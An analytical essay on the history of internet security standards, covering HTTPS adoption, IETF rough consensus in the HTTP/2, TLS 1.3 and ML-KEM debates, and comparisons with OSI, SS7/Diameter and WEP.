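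The one important exception was that browsers block encrypted pages from loading scripts from unencrypted sources, so a newspaper that depended on five advertising networks had to wait until all five supported HTTPS. William Chan of Google's Chrome team raised this problem at an IETF meeting in 2013, according to the HTTP Working Group's *HTTPbis Working Group Minutes*.

### From Netscape to the IETF

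Netscape released version 3 of its encryption system, the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), in 1995. The IETF took it over, renamed it TLS and published it as RFC 2246 in 1999. In 2000, RFC 2818 described how to run HTTP over TLS. Browsers and servers had already been doing this for years, so in this case the running code included the protection before it reached the IETF.

Rescorla (2003), in *The Internet is Too Secure Already*, put the share of web servers with SSL or TLS at about 1%, and said most of those had invalid certificates. The sites that used encryption were mainly those that took payments, because the card industry required it. A news site had little reason to add encryption, because its readers would get most of the benefit.

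Bucknall and colleagues blame practical and economic obstacles for web encryption's slow spread. Certificates cost money, and installing one was hard even for people who knew the field. Aertsen (2016), in *How to bring HTTPS to the masses*, likewise blames technical complexity and poor incentives.

### Rescorla's complaint

Eric Rescorla, who wrote RFC 2818, thought that security engineers were partly to blame. In 2003 he argued that they had plenty of good cryptography but that Internet traffic was still insecure, because they tried to stop every known attack and ended up with products nobody wanted to install. (In the same year, he co-wrote the IETF guidelines that tell authors to assume an attacker who controls the whole network.)

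His two successes were SSL and SSH. Both looked almost the same to the user as what they replaced, needed little outside help, and dealt with a threat that people already feared. SSH was even designed with a known weakness. The first time a user connects to a server, SSH can accept the key the server sends without checking it, and it warns the user only if the key later changes. An attacker who is present at that first connection can therefore deceive the user. Other engineers disliked this at first, but it meant that administrators didn't need to get certificates.

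S/MIME, a system for encrypting email, did require certificates. Most major mail programs included it, but almost nobody used it. Rescorla even considered WEP, the first encryption system for Wi-Fi, much better than nothing. Attackers could break it in minutes, but 28% of wireless networks had it switched on, far more than used IPsec.

He also gave an example of misplaced effort within TLS, involving websites that share one IP address at a hosting company. A browser's request names the site, but in HTTPS the server had to send a certificate before receiving that request, so it couldn't tell which site's certificate to choose. Each encrypted site needed its own IP address. Engineers had already worked out how to solve this by putting the site's name in the browser's opening TLS message, but Rescorla complained that the solution was "held hostage" to other matters, including packet sizes and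 a way to check whether a certificate was still valid.

His evidence is a handful of cases that he chose himself and presented in slides. Still, the later history of HTTPS confirms that he was right about certificates. He was less clearly right that designers should settle for weaker protection. The web kept its certificates, and HTTPS spread after they became free and easy to get. Protection against active attackers was worth keeping, because attackers have since used unencrypted connections to break into particular people's devices (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025, *HTTPS by default*).

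### The rise in use

The best figures come from browsers, which count the pages they load over HTTPS. Google has published Chrome's figures for more than a decade, including in the Chromium Blog post *Here’s to more HTTPS on the web!* (2016). *The State of https Adoption on the Web* (Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for Firefox.

| Date | Measure | Share using HTTPS |
|---|---|---:|
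| 2003 | Web servers | About 1% |
| 2014 | Firefox page loads | Under 30% |
| 2015 | Chrome page loads | 30–45% |
| November 2016 | Chrome page loads | Over 50% |
| About 2020 | Chrome page loads | 95–99% |
| End of 2024 | Firefox page loads, old method | Over 80% |
| Early 2025 | Firefox page loads, new method, without local addresses | 97.5% |
| October 2025 | Chrome page loads, public sites only | 97% to over 99%, depending on the system |

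The two Firefox figures at the end differ mainly because Mozilla changed how it counted. Kerschbaumer and colleagues say the older method understates HTTPS use. In their new data, 92.1% of page loads used HTTPS, 5.5% went to local addresses such as a home router's settings page, and 2.4% went unencrypted over the Internet. Without the local addresses, the encrypted share is 92.1 ÷ 94.5, or 97.5%.

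Even within a single browser, the share of page loads that are encrypted can be misleading. Felt and colleagues imagine two people who search Google, which uses HTTPS, and then read the same nine unencrypted pages. One opens each result in a new tab, so 10% of her page loads are encrypted. The other returns to Google after each page, so his share is 50%.

The average also hides large differences between countries. In early 2025 the share was 98.0% in Denmark but only 51.2% in Sudan and 55.2% in Myanmar. These figures count local addresses as unencrypted, but that can't explain a gap of more than 40 points.

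### What made sites switch

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate company, issued its first certificate in September 2015. Its certificates were free, and a program on a website's server could request, install and renew them automatically. This removed most of c in the adoption formula. By January 2017 Let's Encrypt had more than 20 million active certificates. By late 2025 it was often issuing ten million a day, according to ISRG (2025), the organisation that runs it.

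Let's Encrypt can't account for the whole rise. According to Aas (2025), *A Note from our Executive Director*, 39% of page loads were already encrypted when Let's Encrypt started, and its director doesn't claim all the credit for what followed. The number of certificates among the million most popular sites had already risen by 23% between 2012 and 2013, and many large sites made HTTPS their default after news of surveillance and tampering.

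Those large sites could afford certificates, and they account for much of the traffic. Thompson, Savage and colleagues (2018) found that most page visits were encrypted only because a minority of popular sites supported HTTPS. Let's Encrypt probably mattered more to small sites, many of which didn't have to do anything themselves because hosting companies such as Squarespace and Shopify built it into their services. Each company could act for thousands of sites, much as the Chinese registry signed routes for the country's providers.

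The other proposed causes are easier to rank by their timing and reach:

- **Search ranking.** Google began to favour encrypted sites in its results, but described this as a very lightweight signal. It may have persuaded owners who watch their rankings closely.
- **Government rules.** The White House required federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. The rule reached few sites outside the US government, though it may have set an example.
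- **Browser warnings.** Chrome and Firefox started to warn people about entering passwords on unencrypted pages in early 2017. Encrypted browsing on desktop computers had already risen by more than ten percentage points in 2016, so the warnings can't have started the rise. They could have kept it going, as could the browsers' decision to reserve some new features for encrypted pages.

Kerschbaumer and colleagues list most of these causes but say they can't tell which mattered. Cheaper certificates and pressure from browsers most plausibly explain why small sites adopted encryption, because together they reached nearly all of those sites. For the largest sites, alarm about surveillance seems more important.

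Since about 2020, web encryption has spread slowly. Google contacted companies responsible for much of the remaining unencrypted traffic and found that for many, switching to encryption wasn't especially hard, but nobody had paid attention to it. In October 2026 Chrome began asking users for permission before opening an unencrypted public site. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, explain that the older "Not Secure" label appeared only after the connection had exposed the user's data, and that many people overlooked it. Making the warning a default can protect people who would never turn it on themselves. Only about two million Firefox users have ever turned on a similar setting, and a third of them turned it off again.

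### HTTP/2 and the missing requirement

While HTTPS was still a minority choice, the IETF had a chance to require it. Its HTTP working group was designing HTTP/2, a faster version of the web's protocol, and had started from SPDY, which two Google engineers had written. SPDY ran only over TLS, because its designers wanted more encryption and because network equipment that doesn't understand a new version of HTTP may damage its traffic in transit. Encryption hides the new version from that equipment.

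In August 2013, soon after the first Snowden reports, the group's participants hummed strongly in favour of more encryption but declined to require it, leaving the question open. Eliot Lear of Cisco, in a message quoted by Nottingham (2013), gave some of the reasons: many thousands of small devices had no simple way to get and renew certificates, and users who saw too many certificate warnings would learn to ignore them.

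At the next meeting, in Vancouver that November, the chair, Mark Nottingham, presented five options and asked people to hum for any they couldn't live with. Doing nothing and postponing a decision both met strong opposition. Encryption without checking the server's identity, the kind of compromise Rescorla had recommended ten years before, met less. The two strictest options, one of which required encryption at least for web browsing, drew the weakest objections. *IETF 88 HTTP Security* (Bray, 2013), a first-hand account of the meeting, ranked those two as the leaders.

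Eight days later, in an email to the group, Nottingham (2013) proposed that people browsing the open web should get HTTP/2 only through HTTPS. The specification would still explain how to use HTTP/2 unencrypted. He called this "as close to consensus as we're going to get". Michael Sweet (2013) of Apple objected the same day, warning that the restriction would limit HTTP/2 to sites that could afford it.

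The final standard, published in 2015, does not require encryption. In *tls in http2* (2015), the programmer Daniel Stenberg says there was never a consensus for requiring it. In his account, the most important objection came from schools, prisons, antivirus companies and others who wanted to inspect or store traffic as it passed through a network. The group did agree on a narrower rule that anyone running HTTP/2 over TLS must use TLS 1.2 or later and avoid several weak settings.

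Browser makers settled the matter. Developers of Chrome and Firefox had said in Vancouver that they weren't interested in unencrypted HTTP/2, though Microsoft was. By March 2015 no released browser supported the unencrypted version, so a website that wanted the faster protocol had to adopt HTTPS. This was bundling, one of the methods Ozment and Schechter had suggested for getting protections started. A Firefox user, mark, later asked Mozilla to support unencrypted HTTP/2 because the standard allowed it, but Mozilla didn't add it.

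Rough consensus put web encryption at a disadvantage. HTTP had always worked without encryption, so encryption stayed optional when participants couldn't agree to require it. Nottingham (2014) defended this result in *Strengthening HTTP*. He thought rough consensus and running code worked well for technical choices but gave no guidance on a political one, and that requiring encryption would only drive objectors to older or competing protocols.

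Running code pushed the other way, because browser makers wanted encryption. In the cookie dispute, they had used the same freedom to leave a protection out. They probably chose differently because blocking third-party cookies would have hurt their customers, whereas encryption mainly hurts companies in the middle of the network. An advertising company such as Google still receives its data because it is at the end of the connection. Browser makers still have this power over the web's encryption. Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that in March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting one common type of key used by certificate companies.

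### QUIC leaves no choice

The IETF took the step it had refused for HTTP/2 when it standardised QUIC as RFC 9000 in 2021. QUIC carries the newest version of HTTP and has TLS 1.3 built into the way it opens a connection, with no unencrypted mode. It also encrypts most of the control information that older protocols expose, such as packet numbers. (An observer can work out the keys for the very first packets, so those are less private than the rest.)

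HTTPS had become normal since 2013, so few websites lost anything when encryption became compulsory in QUIC. Nobody was using an unencrypted version of QUIC, because Google's original, which Chrome had run for years, was encrypted too. A network that insisted on inspecting traffic could block QUIC, and browsers would fall back to older protocols. Encryption also helped the companies deploying QUIC, because network equipment can't interfere with details it can't read. The IETF could therefore make the protection compulsory without imposing it on unwilling deployers, since the software already had it and the deployers wanted it.

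### How testing improved TLS 1.3

Running code helped security more directly in TLS 1.3, published as RFC 8446 in 2018 with Rescorla as editor. Researchers had repeatedly found attacks on earlier versions after millions of people were using them. This time, the IETF invited cryptographers to examine the design before it was final. They built mathematical models of successive drafts and used computers to search for attacks or prove that certain kinds were impossible.

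In 2016 Cremers, Horvat and colleagues used this method to find an attack on a proposed way for users to prove their identity partway through a connection. A user who connected to a malicious server could end up signing a message that let the attacker pose as that user elsewhere. The working group changed the design so that the signature covered the connection it belonged to. An interoperability test would not have found the flaw, because two programs could have run the faulty draft together without errors.

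Meanwhile, browser makers and large websites wrote software for the drafts and tried it on real users. These trials uncovered a different kind of problem:

1. A browser's opening message contains the highest version of TLS it supports. A server that knows only an older version should reply with that one, but some servers dropped the connection when they saw a number they didn't recognise. The designers froze the old field at version 1.2 and listed the real versions in a new one.
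2. Connections still failed, because some firewalls and filters on the path expected the rest of the exchange to look like TLS 1.2. In February 2017 a Chrome trial cut off thousands of school laptops in Maryland that were behind one maker's filters.
3. The designers then made a TLS 1.3 connection look like a resumed TLS 1.2 connection, including a dummy message that does nothing, and more of the faulty equipment let it through.

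The trials delayed the standard by perhaps a year. Without them, browsers would have had to choose between broken connections and an automatic retry with an older version, which an attacker can trigger on purpose. DNSSEC's designers had found out about their worst operational problem only after publishing two standards. (Some companies that inspect their own traffic objected to TLS 1.3 for other reasons.)

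### How much of the delay was the IETF's fault

It took about twenty years after RFC 2818 was published for nearly all browsing to use HTTPS. Nobody had to wait for the RFC, since browsers supported SSL before the IETF began work on it. HTTP/2 does not require encryption, but this also made little difference because browsers treated encryption as mandatory.

The IETF is more clearly responsible for the shared-hosting problem. HTTP requests had included the name of the requested site since 1997, but TLS came out in 1999 without an equivalent field, and the IETF didn't publish one until 2003. Old software then prolonged the problem. Internet Explorer on Windows XP never sent the new TLS field, and Microsoft supported XP until 2014, so a hosting company that relied on the field would have turned some visitors away. This is good evidence that a protection is harder to add late. It also means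 Bucknall and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say all the technical pieces were in place by the late 1990s.

Certificates are a harder case. By 2003 the IETF's certificate group had worked for eight years and published 18 RFCs, but Rescorla still complained that getting a certificate took hours. A simple, automatic method came from Let's Encrypt rather than from this group, and the IETF standardised it in 2019, after years of use. However, the companies that sold certificates had little reason to give them away, whatever the IETF published, and Let's Encrypt needed sponsors.

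The largest websites are the best check on this, because they had the money for certificates and separate IP addresses and the staff to install both. Yet in February 2017 half of the top sites still used HTTP by default. Speed was one reason. Roberto Peon, one of SPDY's designers, told the Vancouver meeting that commercial sites avoided HTTPS because it was slower, not because of the cost of certificates. The IETF could have worked on that sooner, but by 2013 Google had already found in experiments that HTTPS was as fast as HTTP or faster in many cases. So the standards process probably caused a few years of the delay, mostly for small sites on shared servers, and the rest came from site owners who saw too little benefit to themselves.

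## Whether rough consensus protects safety mechanisms or blocks them

At one meeting in November 2013, IETF participants agreed by a loud hum to treat mass surveillance as an attack, but could not agree to require encryption in HTTP/2. Rough consensus gives objectors a lot of power, so its effect on safety depends on who objects and what they object to.

### How a chair judges consensus

Resnick (2014) gives the fullest account of the rule in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282). He was worried that IETF decisions were turning into votes. He tells chairs to ask whether anyone can't live with a choice, and why, rather than whether everyone is happy with it. If the group finds that an objection is right, it changes the design. If it understands the problem but decides that fixing it isn't worth the trouble, the chair can declare rough consensus even if the objector still disagrees.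 The group must consider an objection before dismissing it, and should give the objector a reasoned explanation.

In one of Resnick's examples, a few people in a group of more than 100 say that a protocol will congest the network because it has no way to slow down. Nobody replies, and one hundred people then write that the document is ready. Resnick says the group does not have even rough consensus until somebody deals with the congestion problem, whether or not whoever raised it has lost interest and left.

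In the reverse case, one of half a dozen experts wants a more elegant algorithm that runs especially well on his own hardware, and the others answer that the existing one is well understood and works. He gets 100 people, mostly colleagues from his company, to post messages of support. If the chair asks these supporters for new information and none of them replies, the chair can find rough consensus against all 100 of them.

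Humming helps a chair decide where to start a discussion. It shows roughly which option has more support and how strongly people feel, but nobody can count hums exactly, so participants are less likely to mistake the result for a vote. The wording and order of the questions can change the result, which is another reason not to treat it as a decision.

Resnick admits that his account departs from the IETF's 1994 rules, under which the group's "dominant view" should prevail. *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013) criticized him for presenting "fundamental enhancements" to IETF practice as a clarification. RFC 7282 is only informational, so chairs don't have to follow it.

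### What an objection can stop

If chairs follow Resnick, a lone security expert can hold up an unsafe design until someone has a good answer to their objection. But a few implementers can also hold up a protection by explaining that it would be too slow or would break existing products.

Suppose each of 100 participants has a 1% chance of raising an objection that the group can't answer. The chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 300 participants, it is 5%. The calculation is the same whether a proposal would add a protection or remove one, so rough consensus favours the status quo. This should help keep existing protections in place and make new ones harder to add.

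Implementers may have an advantage, though, because they can answer an objection by pointing to working software. In both of Resnick's examples of a properly overruled objection, the winning side points to code that people have already written or widely deployed. That is a sensible reply to someone who prefers a more elegant design, but a chair who doesn't understand an attack may wrongly accept the same reply to the person who found it.

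### The refusal to design for wiretaps

In 1999 an IETF working group had to consider whether its protocols should help governments tap communications, and the steering group put the question to the whole IETF. Its message, *The IETF's position on technology to support legal intercept*, included the argument that if these functions had to exist, IETF involvement might make them more secure and easier to audit. The steering group also asked whether another organisation would do the work if the IETF refused.

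In RFC 2804, the IETF (2000) declined to consider wiretapping requirements when writing standards. It reasoned that laws differ too much between countries, and that a body covering a single jurisdiction could better meet such requirements. It also wanted the security properties of Internet connections to be "as well known as possible", which is harder if a protocol contains a deliberate way in. *Wired*, quoted in *Papers on the history of interactions between the IETF and…*, reported that the decision took four months and thousands of messages.

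The refusal didn't stop companies from building interception. In RFC 3924, published in 2004, Cisco described its design for lawful intercept, and the steering group added a note that such designs were vendor-specific and not a topic for IETF standards. Publishing the design was consistent with the policy, which had favoured describing such designs openly so that people could look for weaknesses.

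### Companies that wanted to read TLS 1.3

The next refusal was harder because the people asking for access wanted to read their own traffic. In older versions of TLS, a browser could encrypt a connection's secret with the server's long-term key. A bank that gave its monitoring equipment a copy of that key could record traffic inside its data centre and decrypt it later to investigate fraud or faults. Anyone who stole the key could also decrypt years of recorded traffic.

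The TLS working group removed this option early in its work on TLS 1.3. Each connection now normally uses fresh keys that both sides delete afterwards, so stealing the long-term key doesn't let anyone decrypt old recordings. In September 2016, with the design nearly finished, a representative of American banks asked the group to restore the option. The group declined. A 2017 draft suggested that servers reuse a key and share it with monitoring equipment, and another proposed requiring the browser's consent. After a discussion in London in March 2018, the group did not adopt the proposal, and the IETF published TLS 1.3 without it that August.

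ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, published its own variant a few months later. A server using it keeps the same key for many connections, and an ordinary TLS 1.3 browser can connect without detecting the difference. ETSI first called it eTLS but renamed it Enterprise Transport Security after the IETF objected. The IETF's refusal kept the mechanism out of its own standard, but a company could still use it on servers it controlled.

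This case slightly changes the earlier prediction, because the advantage belongs to whatever is in the current draft, even over existing practice. Banks were already using the old option, but by 2016 the group's draft had left it out for some time, so anyone who wanted it back needed consensus for a change. The decision to start work on a document is therefore more important than it looks.

### ML-KEM alone or with a second lock

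The longest recent dispute in the TLS group is about how a browser and a server agree on a secret key. Most browsers and servers have used elliptic-curve methods such as X25519. A large enough quantum computer could break these, and an attacker can record traffic now in the hope of decrypting it later. In August 2024, the US standards agency NIST standardised a replacement called ML-KEM, which is based on mathematical structures called lattices. With ML-KEM, the browser sends a public key, the server uses it to wrap a random secret, and only the browser can unwrap that secret.

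A hybrid combines the results of X25519 and ML-KEM, so an attacker has to break both. In October 2025 John Preuß Mattsson reported that Cloudflare's statistics showed about 50% adoption of ML-KEM, mostly in this hybrid. The IESG approved a set of hybrids as a Proposed Standard in February 2026. The dispute is about whether the IETF should also publish a way to use ML-KEM alone.

Andrew Lee (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, argued that the second lock is nearly free, at 32 bytes and less than a millisecond of computing. (The public key for the middle size of ML-KEM is 1,184 bytes, so the addition is under 3%.) Its value is easy to calculate if the two methods fail independently. Let m be the chance that someone breaks ML-KEM while the secret still matters, and e the chance for X25519. The hybrid reduces the risk from m to

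e × m

With m = 5% and e = 20%, the risk falls from 5% to 1%. If X25519 is certain to fail, the hybrid gives no benefit over ML-KEM alone.

Supporters of the separate option mostly don't dispute this. Deirdre Connolly, who wrote the draft, lists simplicity as a reason in her IETF slides, *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3*, since there are no duplicate keys to send and no rules for mixing two methods. Daniel Apon (2026) told the group that many vendors want ML-KEM alone for specific systems. Some of this demand comes from the NSA, whose approved list of algorithms affects what vendors can sell to the government. Nico Williams (2025), in *NSA up to their old tricks*, pointed out that low use at the time was therefore a poor guide to future use.

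Supporters of publication also pointed to running code. Marc Penninga, quoted in *Re: WG Last Call: draft-ietf-tls-mlkem-05* (2026), noted that ML-KEM already had its official TLS numbers, so the only remaining question was whether to document it. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had also decided to include it. Viktor Dukhovni (2026) likewise thought publication would give people who had chosen ML-KEM a stable description of it. Opponents feared that buyers would see an RFC and assume that the IETF recommended ML-KEM.

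### Three last calls

The working group's first last call ended in November 2025. Writing as a chair in *Re: WG Last Call: draft-ietf-tls-mlkem-05*, Joseph Salowey (2025) reported no consensus to publish the document as it stood. A second call followed in February and a third in June. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Marin Ivezic, 2026) reports that Salowey declared rough consensus on 19 July 2026. The chairs put support at "roughly 7/10" among existing participants and people with demonstrated expertise.

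Several well-known cryptographers still objected. Tanja Lange wrote on 6 July that nobody had addressed any of her concerns. Nadim Kobeissi argued that using ML-KEM alone gives up the hybrid's ability to stay secure if one part fails. Another critic, Muhammad Usama Sardar, said the latest version had resolved his technical objections, but he didn't say whether he wanted it published.

The objections did change the document. A point from Jacob Appelbaum led to a warning that ML-KEM reveals raw output from a computer's random number generator to the other side, which could help an attacker if the generator is weak. The draft also explains that its entries in the official registry are marked "N", which means the IETF has not said whether they are suitable. One proposal would have changed this to "D", for discouraged. Connolly objected in later IETF slides that this would put ML-KEM in the same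 category as broken ciphers such as RC4.

Fabiana Da Pieve, a European Commission official, asked the chairs how they had weighed the responses. Salowey replied that there was no fixed threshold and that the chairs "do not intend to release any further detailed analysis". Ivezic, a consultant on quantum security, considers the decision to publish defensible, but not the secrecy. He is right that it is hard for anyone else to check a fraction drawn from a group the chairs selected. Resnick also wanted chairs to judge whether the group had answered each objection, and readers can't tell from "roughly 7/10" whether it had.

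The steering group's wider call for comments, the IESG's *Last Call* (2026), ran until 13 August. Alexey Melnikov's security review, *draft-ietf-tls-mlkem-09 ietf last call Secdir review*, raised no concerns about the document, but he explained that he was not a cryptographer and that judging consensus was not his job. The September working copy, Connolly's *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (2026), was still an informational draft. Under the same decision rule, another IETF group produced a stricter standard for encrypted email with OpenPGP, which allows lattice encryption only in hybrids.

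### Bernstein's appeals

Daniel Bernstein, the cryptographer who designed X25519, has opposed the draft since the chairs announced in April 2025 that the group would adopt it. In *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft*, Bernstein (2025) argued that the chairs were wrong about both the procedure and the result. Under the IETF's rules, such a dispute can go from the chairs to an area director, then the steering group, and finally the IAB.

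Bernstein (2025) says that area director Paul Wouters rejected his first complaint without considering its content. The IESG (2025) answered a second appeal in October, without Wouters taking part. It noted that Bernstein had not responded to a request to remove text that broke an IETF rule. A security area director then reviewed the adoption call and agreed with the chairs that there was rough consensus. On the cr.yp.to blog (2025), Bernstein complained that the director never defined "rough consensus" in this review. The IAB answered one of his appeals in January 2026 and denied another on 30 June.

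His demand for a definition is understandable, but a numerical definition would defeat the purpose of Resnick's rule, which is to stop a majority from overriding a good objection. He has a better case when he asks for reasons, because if chairs can't explain why they consider an objection answered, the objector has little to appeal against except the head count.

Bernstein also accused the IETF of censorship, writing in *NSA and IETF, part 4* (2025) on the cr.yp.to blog that its managers had suppressed a new objection during the November last call. The chairs restricted his messages again during the third call. A supporter quoted in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* (2026) attributed this to a footnote, not to his arguments. Even if the chairs applied the rules correctly, restricting a leading opponent's messages during a last call made it harder for them to show they had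 heard the opposition.

### The lattice results of late 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic reported a quantum algorithm for some problems on the kind of structured lattice that ML-KEM uses, which made ML-KEM's long-term security less certain. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that attacking ML-KEM this way takes vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already impractical. But they expect the algorithm to improve and encourage hybrids that combine different kinds of mathematics. Keegan Ryan also concluded, in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), that the algorithm does not break lattice-based cryptography.

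This supports Bernstein's side less than it first seems to, because the new attack needs a quantum computer, and CIRG says that a much smaller one would break existing systems. Anyone who could run the attack on ML-KEM could therefore also break X25519, so the two risks are not independent here, and the formula e × m makes the hybrid look better than it is. X25519 is still useful against a programming mistake or an attack on ML-KEM that works on ordinary computers, but Anthropic found no improved attack that works on ordinary computers.

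US agencies also said that AI laboratories had found weaknesses in cryptography in use today, without publishing the details. Latacora's *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (2026) infers that these weaknesses probably affect common elliptic curves, including the one used by X25519, the older half of the hybrid. If so, e has gone up and the hybrid adds less protection than the group assumed. The hybrid would still be at least as hard to break as ML-KEM alone, and the discoveries show how quickly confidence in a single method can change.

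### Who has influence

Bernstein's broadest charge is corporate capture. In *Complaint to ISOC regarding IETF management*, sent to the Internet Society's board, Bernstein (2025) says that "paid participants who serve the interests of their masters" dominate IETF decisions. He cites a 2024 survey in which only 31% of 1,060 respondents said that RFCs "almost always" reflect IETF consensus. This is weak evidence of capture, because the other 69% includes people who answered "often", and the question didn't cover who benefits when RFCs don't reflect consensus.

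Bernstein also argues that rough consensus falls short of the legal definition of consensus. American antitrust law gives some protection to standards bodies whose procedures include openness, a balance of interests and consensus. The government defines consensus as requiring "general agreement", and says that objectors should learn what happened to their objections and why. Bernstein is a party to the dispute and his complaint is not a court's finding, but the duty to give reasons is close to what Resnick already asks of chairs.

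The outcomes don't show one group of companies getting its way every time. Banks lost the argument over TLS 1.3, and in the 1990s Netscape and Microsoft couldn't remove the privacy default from the cookie standard, although they could ignore it. In the ML-KEM case, the vendors who wanted a separate option got the working group's approval on the third attempt, but not a recommendation. Counting who writes the most drafts wouldn't show who controls the outcomes either, because an author may be carrying out what the group wants. Connolly was one of the TLS group's three chairs, and stepped aside when the other two judged consensus on her draft.

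Money may matter more because it helps people persist. Someone whose employer pays for standards work can follow a mailing list through three last calls, while a volunteer has to find the time to object again in each one. Resnick's rule should protect volunteers, since an unanswered objection stays open even after its author gives up. In practice, a chair has to keep track of the objection for this to work.

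Both sides also sought more supporters. Apon said he would alert other vendors, but insisted he was not trying to "ballot-stuff". Opponents asked the public to join the mailing list and vote against publication. One participant admitted in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* (2026) to being "part of packing too". Another thought the chairs could ignore people who arrived in July because they had not been members of the group. Under Resnick's test, however, a newcomer's objection should count if it is new and well informed, and a veteran should not count for merely repeating one that has been answered.

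Governments have no formal seats in the IETF, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, but their employees can join the mailing list like anyone else. An NSA employee supported publication during the third call. His message was one among many, but the agency's purchasing rules gave every vendor selling to the US government a reason to want publication.

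## Whether formal or legally mandated standards do better

Unlike the IETF, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, gives governments formal seats, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gives national standards bodies votes. If rough consensus and running code hold protections back, standards from bodies like these should contain better protections, or their protections should come into use sooner. The best-known cases show little sign of either.

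### OSI's security plan

OSI, which lost to the Internet protocols in the 1990s, had a detailed plan for security. In 1989 ISO published a security architecture that lists five kinds of protection: authentication, access control, confidentiality, integrity, and non-repudiation, which stops people from denying that they sent or received a message. It also specifies which of OSI's seven layers, from the cable up to the application, could supply each protection.

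But ISO also turned to security after settling the general design, which it had published as the basic OSI model in 1984. Its security architecture contained no protocol that a programmer could implement. ISO's protocols for encrypting OSI traffic came out in 1995, when few people still expected to run OSI.

Bucknall and colleagues link OSI's failure to the committee process. ISO had to reconcile so many competing interests that its specifications became enormously complex, and programmers struggled to build products that worked together. By the early 1990s, many OSI committees were doing their own work by email over TCP/IP. OSI never had enough users to show whether operators would have switched on its protections.

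One piece of OSI security, the X.509 certificate format, did survive. It was published in 1988 as part of a plan for a worldwide electronic directory, which nobody completed. Netscape used X.509 certificates to identify websites, and RPKI later used them for address blocks. A formal committee designed the format without waiting for running code, but it spread because a company with working software needed it.

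X.509 was formally approved with flaws in its procedure for two parties to prove their identities, which researchers found within about two years. In one version, the sender encrypted a secret and then signed the encrypted text. An attacker could replace the signature with their own, and the recipient would believe that the attacker knew the secret, though the attacker couldn't read it. The certificate format, a separate part of the standard, outlived the procedure.

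### SS7 and the missing check

Telephone networks use Signalling System No. 7 (SS7) to set up calls and to find phones roaming abroad. The ITU's telephone committee published it in 1980, when most of its users were national monopolies that had little reason to distrust each other. A network that receives an SS7 message can't check who sent it. European engineers later added messages for mobile phones without adding a way to check the sender.

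Suppose a Swedish customer is travelling in Spain. Her home network needs to know where to send her calls and texts, so the Spanish network reports that she has arrived. An attacker can misuse this as follows:

1. The attacker rents access to SS7 from an operator or a middleman.
2. The attacker tells her home network that her phone has moved to a network the attacker controls.
3. The home network can't check the claim, so it updates its records.
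4. Her bank texts her a login code, and the home network delivers it to the attacker.

In 2017 a German operator, O2-Telefónica, confirmed that thieves had emptied customers' bank accounts in roughly this way.

Other messages reveal where a phone is. *Bad Connection*, a report by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, describes two tracking campaigns. One targeted a company executive in November 2024 through several 3G and 4G networks. The other used a text message with hidden commands for the SIM card. The attackers used addresses and equipment associated with operators in at least 16 countries and Jersey, and reused some addresses for years. Citizen Lab warns that this doesn't prove the operators took part, because operators rent out addresses and attackers can fake them.

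It is hard to tell how common these attacks are. CTIA, the American mobile industry's lobby, said that four carriers had detected no such tracking inside the United States since 2018. But 404 Media reported in 2024 that an official at CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, had described recent attacks there. His account also differed from CISA's official statements. CISA commissioned an expert report in 2022 but never published it. EPIC, a privacy group, obtained it through a lawsuit and released it in November 2026. EPIC says the report shows that the government has known since at least 2022 that attackers were exploiting SS7.

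### The same operators with an IETF protocol

Most 4G and 5G roaming uses Diameter, a newer protocol from the IETF. *Diameter Base Protocol* (Loughney and Zorn, 2012) is its current core specification. Diameter requires neighbouring machines to protect every connection between them with TLS, a close relative of TLS, or a separate mechanism such as IPsec (Tschofenig, 2016, *Diameter AVP-Level Security*).

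According to Citizen Lab, operators have largely failed to put these protections in place and still trust each other's messages much as they did with SS7. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the history of these standards. The same industry received a protocol without authentication from a treaty body and one with compulsory protection from the IETF, and its networks remained open to many of the same attacks. The economic explanation predicts this result, because a customer who is being tracked seldom finds out, while the operator would have to pay for the protection and might lose income from renting out access.

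The IETF's design also has a gap, because messages between operators usually pass through other companies and protection between neighbours only identifies the company that handed over the message. An attacker who has rented legitimate access could get in even if every operator obeyed the specification. Networks also translate SS7 messages into Diameter to communicate with older networks. *On Security Research Towards Future Mobile Network Generations* (2017) points out that this lets attackers exploit SS7's weaknesses through Diameter until every operator has moved to Diameter. Moving would help, but researchers have also found flaws in Diameter unrelated to SS7.

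### WEP, approved by ballot

The IEEE, an engineering association, writes the Wi-Fi standards and approves them by formal ballot, in which a draft needs at least 75% support. Its first Wi-Fi standard, in 1997, included optional encryption called WEP, but the encryption didn't work.

WEP combines a secret key with a 24-bit number that the sender attaches to each packet. A cipher called RC4 turns the two into a stream of bits, K, which the sender adds to the message P to get the encrypted text C = P ⊕ K. (The symbol ⊕ means adding bits without carrying, so that adding the same bits twice cancels them out.) If two packets use the same number, they have the same K, and an eavesdropper can add the encrypted texts together:

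C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

The key has disappeared. Anyone who knows or can guess one message can now read the other.

There are only 2²⁴ possible numbers, or about 16.8 million, so a network sending full-sized packets at 11 megabits per second would use them all in about five hours. If devices choose the numbers at random, there is an even chance of a repeat after about 4,800 packets. In 2001 Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir published a worse attack, which recovers the secret key itself, and by 2007 other researchers could do this in under a minute.

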